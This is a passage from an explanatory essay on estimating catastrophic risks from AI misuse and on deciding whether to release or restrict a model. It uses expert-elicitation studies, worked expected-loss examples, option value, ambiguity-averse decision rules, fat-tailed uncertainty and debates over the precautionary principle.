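A risk model sets out those other steps and puts a number on each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to the end, and the harm it does. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, first without AI and then with an AI model that has reached a given benchmark score. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from every range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a range for the total risk.

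Uncertainty grows quickly in such a calculation. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, and each attempt must pass three stages with a 10% chance of success at each. The best guess is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one per century. Now suppose each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, so the 95% range for each stage is 3.3% to 30%. The width of the range for successful attacks depends on whether the errors are related. The table assumes that the errors follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

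| Errors in the four numbers | 95% range, attacks per century | Average, attacks per century |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.11 to 9 | 1.9 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.03 to 32 | 4.8 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.01 to 81 | 12 |

Independent errors partly cancel out because some guesses are too high and others too low, but errors that share a cause do not. For example, if experts underestimate how capable a model is, they will underestimate how much it helps at every stage. The best guess in every row is one attack per century, but the average rises because a few very bad possibilities outweigh many mild ones.

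So it matters which figure a developer compares with a risk threshold. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution, in which most of the probability may lie well below the average. But someone who wants to limit expected deaths has to use the average, because the bad outcomes account for most of those deaths.

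In this example, even a trial that measured one of the four numbers exactly would narrow the range only from 0.11–9 to 0.15–6.7, if the errors were independent.

Real risk models get their inputs from small groups of experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated a single step, the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware. The baseline without AI was 25%. The experts' estimates averaged 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark.

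Much of that width came from a split between two discussion groups that had the same information about the task. Given a model that could solve one particularly hard task, three experts in one group settled on estimates of 55% to 60%, while two in the other both settled on 33%. The first group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited technical ability. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to help with the messy work of a real attack. Adding more puzzles to the benchmark would not resolve that disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies instead.

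Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built full models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. Nine experts supplied figures for one model. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about more capable hypothetical AI systems, the ones for which a developer would most need an answer. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

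These nine models are Bayesian networks, which record how each uncertain quantity depends on the others. If two stages of an attack both depend on the AI's programming ability, a new test result changes the estimates for both, so the calculation doesn't have to treat their errors as independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to set risk thresholds. They work through the example of phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages. Phishing has plenty of past cases, but for an attack that has never happened, experts would have to guess both the quantities and the links between them.

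### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI. Forecasters have no similar past events from which to estimate a frequency, and no well-tested theory of AI and society like the one used to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. They therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is for rare events.

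The epidemic forecasts show how serious the checking problem is, even for a smaller catastrophe with more history. If one expert puts the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the probability of ten years without one is 97% on the first estimate and 86% on the second. Such a decade would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour that figure by 20 to 1.

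One reply is that if the evidence is too unreliable to justify an estimate of 5%, it is also too unreliable to justify treating the risk as zero, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were small. Another is that stating numbers makes people accountable and shows where they disagree. The split over hacking puzzles came to light only because the experts had to write down percentages.

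Forecasters can also build a track record on related questions that get answers, as they did with the laboratory trial. That helps only if skill at predicting a trial carries over to predicting a catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal doubts that data from ordinary conditions can support estimates for the extreme conditions that matter.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts need a list of possible events before they can assign probabilities, and that nobody can write a complete list for advanced AI. They propose that one team invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would make the list longer, but it would still be incomplete. American insurers already use a similar method for imaginary terrorist attacks.

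Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Screening DNA orders might qualify, since it also defends against attackers who do not use AI. Withholding a model is harder to justify this way, because its drawbacks are certain and its benefit depends almost entirely on how large the risk is. The objection is therefore strongest against the most burdensome restrictions.

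### Where the evidence conflicts

Trial results differ from expert forecasts of how fast the danger is growing. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they also expected the AI of mid-2025 to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. A plausible explanation is that test scores had risen faster than practical usefulness, as the sceptical group of cybersecurity experts had argued about hacking. But the laboratory trial's uncertainty interval is too wide to confirm this, and the trial covered only novices.

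The forecasts also conflict with each other. In the institute's first survey, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% a year once AI matched the virologists. AI had done so before the second survey began, yet the median answer was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that a developer should be wary of a threshold that relies on what experts say they would believe after a future test result.

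Most of the uncertainty about catastrophic risk lies outside what the trials measure. The trial's interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, covers an 11-fold range, while the middle half of the outbreak forecasts covered a 200-fold range. A trial six times the size would narrow the uncertainty about what novices can do, but not about how many people would attempt an attack or how far an outbreak would spread. The forecasts moved much closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's answers, but the survey cannot show how much of this shift came from the trial's evidence and how much from a wish not to stand out.

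## What decision theory says about acting before the uncertainty narrows

A developer must either release a model or hold it back, even when expert forecasts of the risk differ 200-fold. Decision theory offers rules for choosing on the evidence at hand and for judging when better evidence is worth waiting for.

### Comparing expected losses

The simplest rule weighs each possible loss by its probability. Let C be the cost of restricting a model, including the benefits people go without. Let L be the loss that the restriction would prevent, and p the probability that release leads to that loss. Release then has an expected loss of p × L, while restriction costs C for certain. The developer should restrict if p × L is greater than C, which means

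p > C/L.

Suppose C is 1 and L is 100, in the same unit, so the threshold is 1%. Suppose also that the developer's uncertainty about p is lognormal, with a median of 0.5% and a 90% credible interval from 0.05% to 5%. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of ln p. Here σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.4, so the mean is about 1.3%.

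The median is below the line and the mean is above it, so a developer who goes by the median releases the model, and one who goes by the mean restricts it. The rule calls for the mean, since the expected loss is 1.3 from release and 1 from restriction. It favors restriction even though there is a 69% chance that p is below 1%, in which case release would have been the better choice.

If C is 2 instead, the line moves to 2%. The mean is below that line, which favors release, but the upper end of the interval, at 5%, is still above it. A developer who restricts whenever the interval crosses the line would accept a loss of 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1.3.

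When a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average loss, makes a single choice, the width of the interval affects the decision only by changing the mean. They should make the same decision for a known risk of 1.3% as for a very uncertain risk that averages 1.3%. With a median of 0.5%, the mean reaches 1% once the interval extends a factor of about seven in each direction. At a factor of three, the mean is only 0.6%, and the developer should release.

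Width also matters if losses are non-linear. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 10 or 190, which still averages 100, but doubling a harm makes it four times as bad. If a harm of 100 counts as 100, a harm of 10 counts as 1 and a harm of 190 counts as 361. The average is then 181, so the threshold for acting drops from 1% to about 0.55%.

L covers only the loss that restriction prevents. If a competitor would soon release a similar model anyway, so that restriction averts only half the harm, L falls to 50 and the threshold for restricting rises to 2%. The developer could also release the model with safeguards. If these cost 0.2 and prevent 80% of the harm, the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.27 = 0.47, which is lower than for either full restriction or release without safeguards.

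### Paying for a better test

A developer may also be able to hold the model back for a while and test it further. Suppose the hold causes a loss of 0.25, no harm can occur during it, and a perfect test at the end reveals whether release would cause the catastrophe. The developer then restricts the model only if the test shows that it would, which has a probability of 1.3%. The expected loss is 0.25 + 0.013 × 1, or about 0.26, compared with 1 for restricting at once and 1.3 for releasing at once.

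The gain shrinks quickly as the test gets worse. If the test misses a share m of real dangers and raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless models, the expected cost is

0.25 + 0.013 × (1 − m) + 0.987 × f + 1.33 × m.

The second and third terms are the loss from restricting after an alarm, and the last is the expected loss from dangers that the test misses.

An evaluation can realistically aim to narrow the range for p, but it cannot reveal the future. If a study determined p exactly, the developer would restrict if p was above 1% and release otherwise, but would still face the remaining risk. The table gives the expected loss for both kinds of test, including 0.25 for the hold.

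| What the test delivers | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Whether the catastrophe would happen, with no errors | 0.26 |
| The same, wrong 10% of the time in each direction | 0.49 |
| The same, wrong 20% of the time | 0.72 |
| The same, wrong 30% of the time | 0.95 |
| The same, wrong 40% of the time | 1.19 |
| The exact value of p | 0.80 |
| An interval for p half as wide, on a logarithmic scale | 0.87 |
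| An interval for p a quarter narrower | 0.98 |

Restricting at once carries a loss of 1, so the hold isn't worthwhile for a test that is wrong more than about 32% of the time, or for a study that narrows the interval by much less than a quarter. Evaluators can never eliminate the interval, but they can sometimes halve it, which gives most of the benefit of knowing p exactly.

Misses do more damage than false alarms here. A test that catches every dangerous model but flags half of the harmless ones has an expected loss of 0.76, compared with 0.92 for a test that flags no harmless models but misses half of the dangerous ones. The second test is barely better than restriction. Dangerous-capability evaluations tend to resemble it, because a model's failure to perform a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

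The hold must also cause little loss. If the developer is waiting for a perfect test, holding is better than restricting at once as long as the hold causes a loss below 0.99. If the developer is waiting for a study that reveals only p, the limit is about 0.45.

### Option value and irreversibility

Waiting is most valuable when one of the choices can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether a society should develop a piece of wilderness. A society that preserves the land can still develop it later, but development is permanent. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preservation has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even if they are not averse to risk. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year.

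The effect is clearest in the running example when C is 2. Immediate release then has a lower expected loss than permanent restriction, 1.3 compared with 2. But holding the model for a perfect test lowers the expected loss to 0.28, and holding it for a study that reveals p lowers it to 1.03, so immediate release is the wrong choice if either is available. Publishing a model's weights is the nearest equivalent to clearing the wilderness, because nobody can recall them.

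Economists measure this benefit in two ways. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The other measure comes from the theory of investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning once the decision-maker has chosen to preserve, while the investment measure is the net value of preserving. With C at 2 and a perfect test, the quasi-option value is about 1.31 and the investment measure about 1.06, because the investment measure also subtracts the 0.25 lost by holding.

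Irreversibility does not always favour delay. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as permanent as the damage it prevents, as with investment in single-use equipment such as fishing boats. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, makes the same point about greenhouse gases. Society can't easily take back the gas it has emitted or a huge investment in clean energy that later proves partly unnecessary. Delaying a useful medical AI model can also cause permanent loss if patients die while it is on hold.

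A developer can also learn about a model's danger by releasing it. Suppose the developer offers the model only through its own servers and can withdraw it at any time. If a trial period exposes the world to a tenth of the total risk, and reveals any danger before the world is exposed to the rest, the expected loss is about 0.15, compared with 0.26 for holding the model back and then running a perfect test. The argument fails if the first sign of danger is the catastrophe, or if someone steals the model during the trial.

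Later economists found that the prospect of learning more does not always justify more caution today, even where damage is permanent. Larry Epstein proved in 1980 that the effect of this prospect depends on how the future value of today's choice varies with people's beliefs. His condition gives no clear answer for many pollution problems because emissions or exposures add up, so today's actions change how much harm people will face later as well as which choices they will have.

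In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out whether the prospect of better science should make people consume less now of a product whose toxicity is uncertain. In their simple model, people consume the product in two periods and suffer damage in the second, in proportion to the total they have consumed. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the product is.

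Two effects work against each other. Better information lets people use the product freely if it turns out to be safe, so they expect to be better off in future and have less reason to hold back today. But they will also take larger risks after good news, which makes the future more variable, and prudent people set something aside against a variable future. Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect wins only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. With v as the utility function (which gives the value of each level of consumption), the condition is

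−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

For the utility functions that economists use most often, this means a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Empirical estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, and climate economists often assume 2. In a numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of good information cut present consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reverse the accumulation. With a coefficient of 2, it increased present consumption when the accumulation was reversible. When the accumulation was irreversible, present consumption rose for some amounts of information and fell for others.

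This weakens any general claim that uncertainty and the prospect of learning more justify early restriction, but it applies best to harms that build up gradually with use. Publishing a model's weights is closer to the all-or-nothing choice that Arrow and Fisher studied. The case for waiting is stronger there, provided that delaying release has little downside and the test is informative.

### Choosing with a range instead of a probability

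All of these calculations use a mean, which requires a full distribution. The lognormal curve in the example is an assumption. An evaluator may be willing to say only that the risk is between 0.05% and 5%, with no view on which values are more likely. Uncertainty in which no single probability is well supported is called ambiguity. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, count aversion to ambiguity as a third economic reason for early protection, after irreversibility and prudence.

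Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, illustrate the idea with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has ever seen the other tossed. A person asked for a single probability of heads might say 50% for both, yet still prefer to bet on the coin with the record. Standard expected-utility theory treats the two bets as identical, so it can't account for that preference.

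The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, defends the standard theory and advises policymakers: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". On this view, a developer who lacks firm probabilities should act on the best available estimate. Critics reply that officials can reasonably refuse to base a major decision on guesswork, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about extinction forecasts.

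Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known alternative, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The decision-maker calculates each action's expected result under every probability in the range, then chooses the action whose worst expected result is least bad. In the example, release has a worst expected loss of 5 (at a risk of 5%) and restriction has a loss of 1, so a decision-maker following this rule would restrict, as they would for any C below 5.

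Bradley and colleagues consider maxmin arguably too cautious, because it uses only the worst end of the range. A range of 0% to 5% would produce the same decision as one of 4.9% to 5%. The rule is also less protective than it looks, since it favours restriction here only because the loss from restriction is known. If that loss might be anything up to 10, for example because the model could speed up work on a vaccine, the worst case for restriction is a loss of 10 and maxmin favours release.

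The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best ends of the interval. If the weight on the worst end is α, release has a value of 5α + 0.05(1 − α). This exceeds 1 when α is above 0.19, in which case the developer should restrict. The weight expresses pessimism or caution, and no measurement of the model can determine it, so two developers with the same data can reach different decisions without either making a mistake.

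The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule for choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best choice in hindsight. If the risk is really 5%, a developer who released has an expected loss of 5 when restriction would have meant a loss of 1, a regret of 4. If the risk is really 0.05%, a developer who restricted has a loss of 1 when release would have meant an expected loss of 0.05, a regret of 0.95. Restriction has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule favors it. With only these two options, the rule favors restriction whenever C/L is below the midpoint of the range, about 2.5%.

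The table gives the risk figure that each rule compares with C/L, and the resulting decision at three costs of restriction, with L still at 100.

| Rule | Risk figure | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with a lognormal distribution | 1.3% | Restrict | Release | Release |
| Hurwicz, with 30% weight on the worst end | 1.5% | Restrict | Release | Release |
| Minimax regret | 2.5% | Restrict | Restrict | Release |
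| Maxmin | 5% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

When C is 1, the rules again lead to different choices if we add the option of safeguards that add 0.2 to the loss and prevent 80% of the harm. With safeguards, the expected loss is 0.21 at the low end of the range and 1.2 at the high end. Maxmin still selects full restriction, which has a worst-case loss of 1. Minimax regret selects the safeguards, because their loss is never more than 0.2 above that of the best choice.

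The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would take can change the decision. Suppose the developer in the first example, who could only release or restrict the model, could also publish the weights. Publishing would gain 4 at the low end of the risk range and lose 20 at the high end. Its maximum regret is 19, so it is rejected under the rule. But the possible gain of 4 raises the maximum regret of restriction to 5 and that of ordinary release to 4.05, which switches the choice from restriction to release. It is hard to see why a rejected option should reverse the ranking of the other two.

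The rules disagree much less when a good test is available at an acceptable loss. Holding for a perfect test, at a loss of 0.25, has an expected loss between 0.25 and 0.30 across the whole range. It therefore ranks above release and restriction under both maxmin and minimax regret, and under the Hurwicz rule for any weight above about 4% on the worst end.

### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

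None of these rules settles how wide the range should be. Maxmin will forbid almost anything if the range includes every probability that the evidence does not strictly exclude, but it may miss a serious danger if the range includes only the most plausible values. Hill (2013) proposes in *Confidence and decision* that the width should depend on the stakes. The more a decision matters, the more confidence the decision-maker needs in a probability before relying on it.

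In Hill's example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. Experts put the probability of damage at no more than 1 in 100,000, with some disagreement, and the governor approves the factory. The project falls through, and a developer proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that pollen will reach other farms is the same, but the possible benefits and harms are both a thousand times greater, and the governor hesitates. Under standard theory, this is inconsistent, because multiplying every outcome by the same number should not change the choice. In Hill's account, the governor trusts the experts enough for the smaller decision but not for the larger one.

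A simplified version uses an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. One bet wins $10,000 on a blue ball and loses $1 million on a red one. If ten balls are red, as the advisers' upper estimate has it, the bet has an expected value of $9,989.90, and the governor accepts. A second bet is a thousand times larger. For this one, the governor relies only on what is certain, which is that the chance of drawing red is at most 1%. At 1%, the bet has an expected value of minus $100,000.

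In Hill's formal model, the decision-maker has a set of nested ranges. The smallest contains the best estimates, and each larger one adds less plausible values. A function Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient assigns a range to each level of stakes, and the decision-maker applies a rule such as maxmin to that range. For statistical studies, Hill suggests that people might use 90% intervals when little is at stake and 99% intervals when a lot is.

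In the running example with C at 2, the line is 2%. For a minor harm, such as the possible leak of a firm's routine documents, the developer could use the 50% interval, which runs from 0.19% to 1.3%. Its upper end is below the line, so the developer releases the model. If the harm and the loss from restriction are both a thousand times greater, the line is still 2%, but the developer switches to the 99% interval, which runs from 0.014% to 18%. Its upper end is above the line, so the developer restricts the model. Minimizing expected loss leads to the same decision in both cases.

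Bradley and colleagues recommend this approach for using the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which attach levels of confidence to ranges of probability. One advantage is that it only requires ranking levels of confidence, such as medium or high. Rival theories require a numerical weight for every possible probability, and someone who can't give a precise probability will hardly find it easier to give precise weights. Another advantage is that scientists can report the ranges and leave the people responsible for the decision to choose how cautious to be.

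For the same reason, Bradley and colleagues want scientists to give several ranges for the same quantity. An IPCC report might put the chance of a very strong climate response below 10% with medium confidence and below 20% with high confidence. An evaluator who publishes only a 95% interval has in effect chosen a level of caution for the reader.

The main objection is that the theory does not specify how much confidence a given stake requires, and that choice can determine whether a developer releases. A developer who uses the 99% interval will restrict unless the loss from restricting exceeds 18, nearly a fifth of the loss from the catastrophe. With the 80% interval, which ends at 3%, the developer will release if the loss from restricting exceeds 3. A company could also divide a large decision into many small releases and assess each one with a narrow interval.

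Different groups may also mean different things by "high confidence", and Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that no common scale exists. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply a related proposal coherently and that the result might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill defended the proposal in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025). In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), Hill treats the decision-maker's preferences as indeterminate when confidence falls short. This describes many release decisions more accurately than any rule that always produces an answer.

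### When the extremes dominate the average

So far we have assumed that the loss, L, is known. Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the size of the loss is so uncertain that the expected loss is infinite.

People learn most from data about common outcomes and least about extreme ones. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how much this matters by comparing two distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. One is a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, so the probability of extreme values quickly becomes negligible. The other is a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, so that probability falls much more slowly. It is hard to tell the two apart from observations near the middle, but the chance of at least 10°C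 is 1.4% with the fat tail and less than one in a million with the thin one.

Uncertainty about a model's parameters makes the tails of its predictions fatter. If warming follows a normal distribution with a known spread, extreme values are very rare. But when people have to estimate the spread from limited data, they must allow for it being larger than it seems, which gives the combined distribution a fat tail. More data make that tail thinner, but never as thin as a normal distribution's.

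Weitzman's dismal theorem combines a fat tail of bad outcomes with a strong aversion to ruin. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than their probability falls. There is then no upper limit on how much society should give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

For a simpler version using the running example, suppose the harm is at least 20, and that harms ten times as large are a tenth as likely. Counting harms up to 2,000, the average L is about 92 and the threshold for restriction is 1.1%. Counting harms up to 2 million, the average is 230 and the threshold is 0.43%. Including still larger harms lowers the threshold further, so the decision depends on the largest harm the analyst counts. If harms ten times as large were only a hundredth as likely, the average would level off at 40 as larger harms were included.

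Weitzman accepts that nobody should take an infinite loss literally, and limits it by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. But the result depends heavily on that value. In one of his examples, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If civilisation is worth about 1,000 years of consumption per person, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If it is worth 100 years, the same formula gives 33%. Weitzman calls the theorem a generalised precautionary principle, but leaves open how much caution it warrants and notes that proposed remedies may also have fat tails.

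William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs special assumptions. He shows that the expected value becomes infinite only if the tail is very fat compared with people's aversion to risk and if they regard zero consumption as infinitely bad. The second assumption leads to absurd choices, such as spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰.

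Nordhaus also objects that the theorem has no implications for policy. If no available action can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes do not affect the choice between actions, however bad they are. The same holds for a developer whose restraint would not stop others from building an equally dangerous model.

Nordhaus then looked for evidence of a fat enough tail. Ice-core records suggested an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, whereas Weitzman had assumed a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, but the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were more averse to risk than economists usually find. This second test is weaker than the first because a country in collapse can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which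 would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

Later evidence on the dismal theorem is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated tail thickness in three widely used climate-economy models. The results from two did not support the theorem, and those from the third did when the distant future was given substantial weight. A survey of published estimates gave qualified support. Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

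He also offers a more practical check that anyone can run. An engineer writing a building code can plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000, and see whether the recommended distance from the fault levels off. If it does, the analysis still works, though the tail may be important. If the distance keeps growing, the engineer can't rely on the average.

With L fixed at 100, the running example passes this check, because p cannot exceed 100%. Values of p up to 5% contribute 0.8 percentage points to the mean. Including values up to 20% raises the total to 1.2, and including values up to 50% raises it to 1.3, after which it hardly changes. But the threshold for restricting the model is a mean of 1%, so a developer who excludes values above 5% as far-fetched will release the model, and one who includes them will restrict it.

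## The precautionary principle and the dispute over applying it to AI

Environmental regulators faced far-fetched dangers long before AI developers did. West Germany based its environmental policy on a principle of precaution in the mid-1970s. By the early 2000s, at least 14 international documents contained versions of it, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

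The 2025 laboratory trial is a test case for what the principle implies for AI. A developer might promise to restrict any model that at least doubles novices' success. That threshold is a ratio of 2, which lies inside the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

### Three claims under one name

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

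A stronger wording came from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) published the meeting's statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

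These texts contain three claims, and people can accept one without the others. Under the Rio wording, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, so the developer can't defend doing nothing by saying that the interval includes harmless values. But Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that anyone who gives a different reason for inaction, such as cost, still complies with that wording.

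The Wingspread wording adds that an uncertain threat justifies action, so the developer has to do something about the model, though the statement doesn't specify what. It also requires the proponent, here the developer, to prove safety, so the model stays restricted until the developer has evidence that rules out the dangerous capability. This trial does not provide that evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that, contrary to a common misreading, the proponent has to meet a set standard of proof, which need not be certainty.

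The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein quotes, distinguishes four versions of the principle. The table applies each to the model in the trial.

| Version | Requirement | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A government may restrict it but need not |
| Margin of safety | Keep well below the level at which harm is expected | Lower the line, for example to 1.5, which is still inside the interval |
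| Best available technology | Use the best protection unless proponents show there is no appreciable risk | Release it with the best available safeguards |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless proponents show there is no appreciable risk | Withhold it |

Two people can both support "the precautionary principle" and disagree about whether to release a model. Sunstein accepts the weak versions and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

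### Risks on both sides

Sunstein criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that because regulation creates risks too, a principle that forbids every risky step forbids the activity, the regulation and everything in between, so it gives no guidance.

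The strong precautionary principle prohibits both releasing and withholding a model that is good at finding software flaws. Attackers could use a released model to break into hospital computer systems, but without access to the model, hospital staff could miss flaws they would otherwise have found and repaired.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. For instance, a developer who withholds a medical model will never meet the patients it would have helped, so the harm to them is easy to overlook.

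The economist Alan Randall, as cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that Sunstein attacks a principle few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a strong version that shifts the burden of proof on safety, partly because firms then know they must research the risks of their products.

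But requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies does not fully answer Sunstein. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel notes that the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of a precaution meet the same standard of evidence. This could well happen with hacking, where attackers and defenders want the same tool. It is less likely with step-by-step help with making viruses, which far fewer people need for protection.

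### Any conceivable catastrophe

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell explain his objection to what he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires the remedy if catastrophic damage is even possible.

Manson compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But for all anyone knows, there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution could conceivably lead to a catastrophe of its own. Withholding a model, for example, might leave the world without a vaccine it needs.

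Testing can't satisfy the catastrophe principle either, because the upper bound on a model's success rate stays above zero no matter how many tasks the model fails.

The usual answer is to require a minimum of plausibility. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists several names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The model in the randomised trial easily meets it, because the trial's 95% interval includes a doubling of novices' success.

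But it is unclear how much evidence makes a threat plausible. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. If the standard is very low, Manson's objection applies, and if it is high, the principle no longer covers the uncertain threats it was meant to address.

### Peterson's impossibility result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the principle cannot serve as a rule for choosing between actions because it contradicts other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more general of Peterson's two theorems, which has four conditions:

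- **Precaution:** if one action is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, choose the other. This applies when the catastrophes are equally bad and their likelihood is not negligible.
- **Trade-offs:** if an action's ordinary results become worse, some reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** never prefer one action to another that turns out at least as well in every possible situation.
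- **Ordering:** the decision-maker can rank all the actions consistently.

No one can satisfy all four conditions. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks some useful answers but makes a catastrophe less likely. According to the trade-off condition, some reduction in risk would make the filtered and unfiltered models equally good. But if that reduction is large enough for the precaution condition to apply, the filtered model must be better. Peterson concludes that we should give up the precaution condition, though he allows that precaution might still guide what people believe or how they make decisions.

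Boyer-Kassem rejects three of the premises. Peterson's framework needs a list of possible outcomes, but people often invoke precaution because they fear surprises, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. The trade-off condition assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a risk of catastrophe, which many supporters of precaution deny. Boyer-Kassem also thinks the precaution condition misstates the principle, because the condition compares only the most likely catastrophe from each action.

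The philosopher Rush Stewart shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) that contradictions remain even if people cannot compare every probability or value. One of his proofs uses a version of precaution that rules out neither of two options if they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, which conflicts with the requirement to choose the option with better ordinary prospects. Stewart acknowledges that supporters could drop that part of the principle and let other considerations break the tie, but his second theorem does not rely on that part.

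The result still allows a risk threshold, below which a developer can trade risk against benefits and above which no benefit is enough. This rule gives up the precaution condition below the threshold and the trade-off condition above it. It works only if the developer can tell whether the model's risk is above or below the threshold.

### Letting the worst case decide

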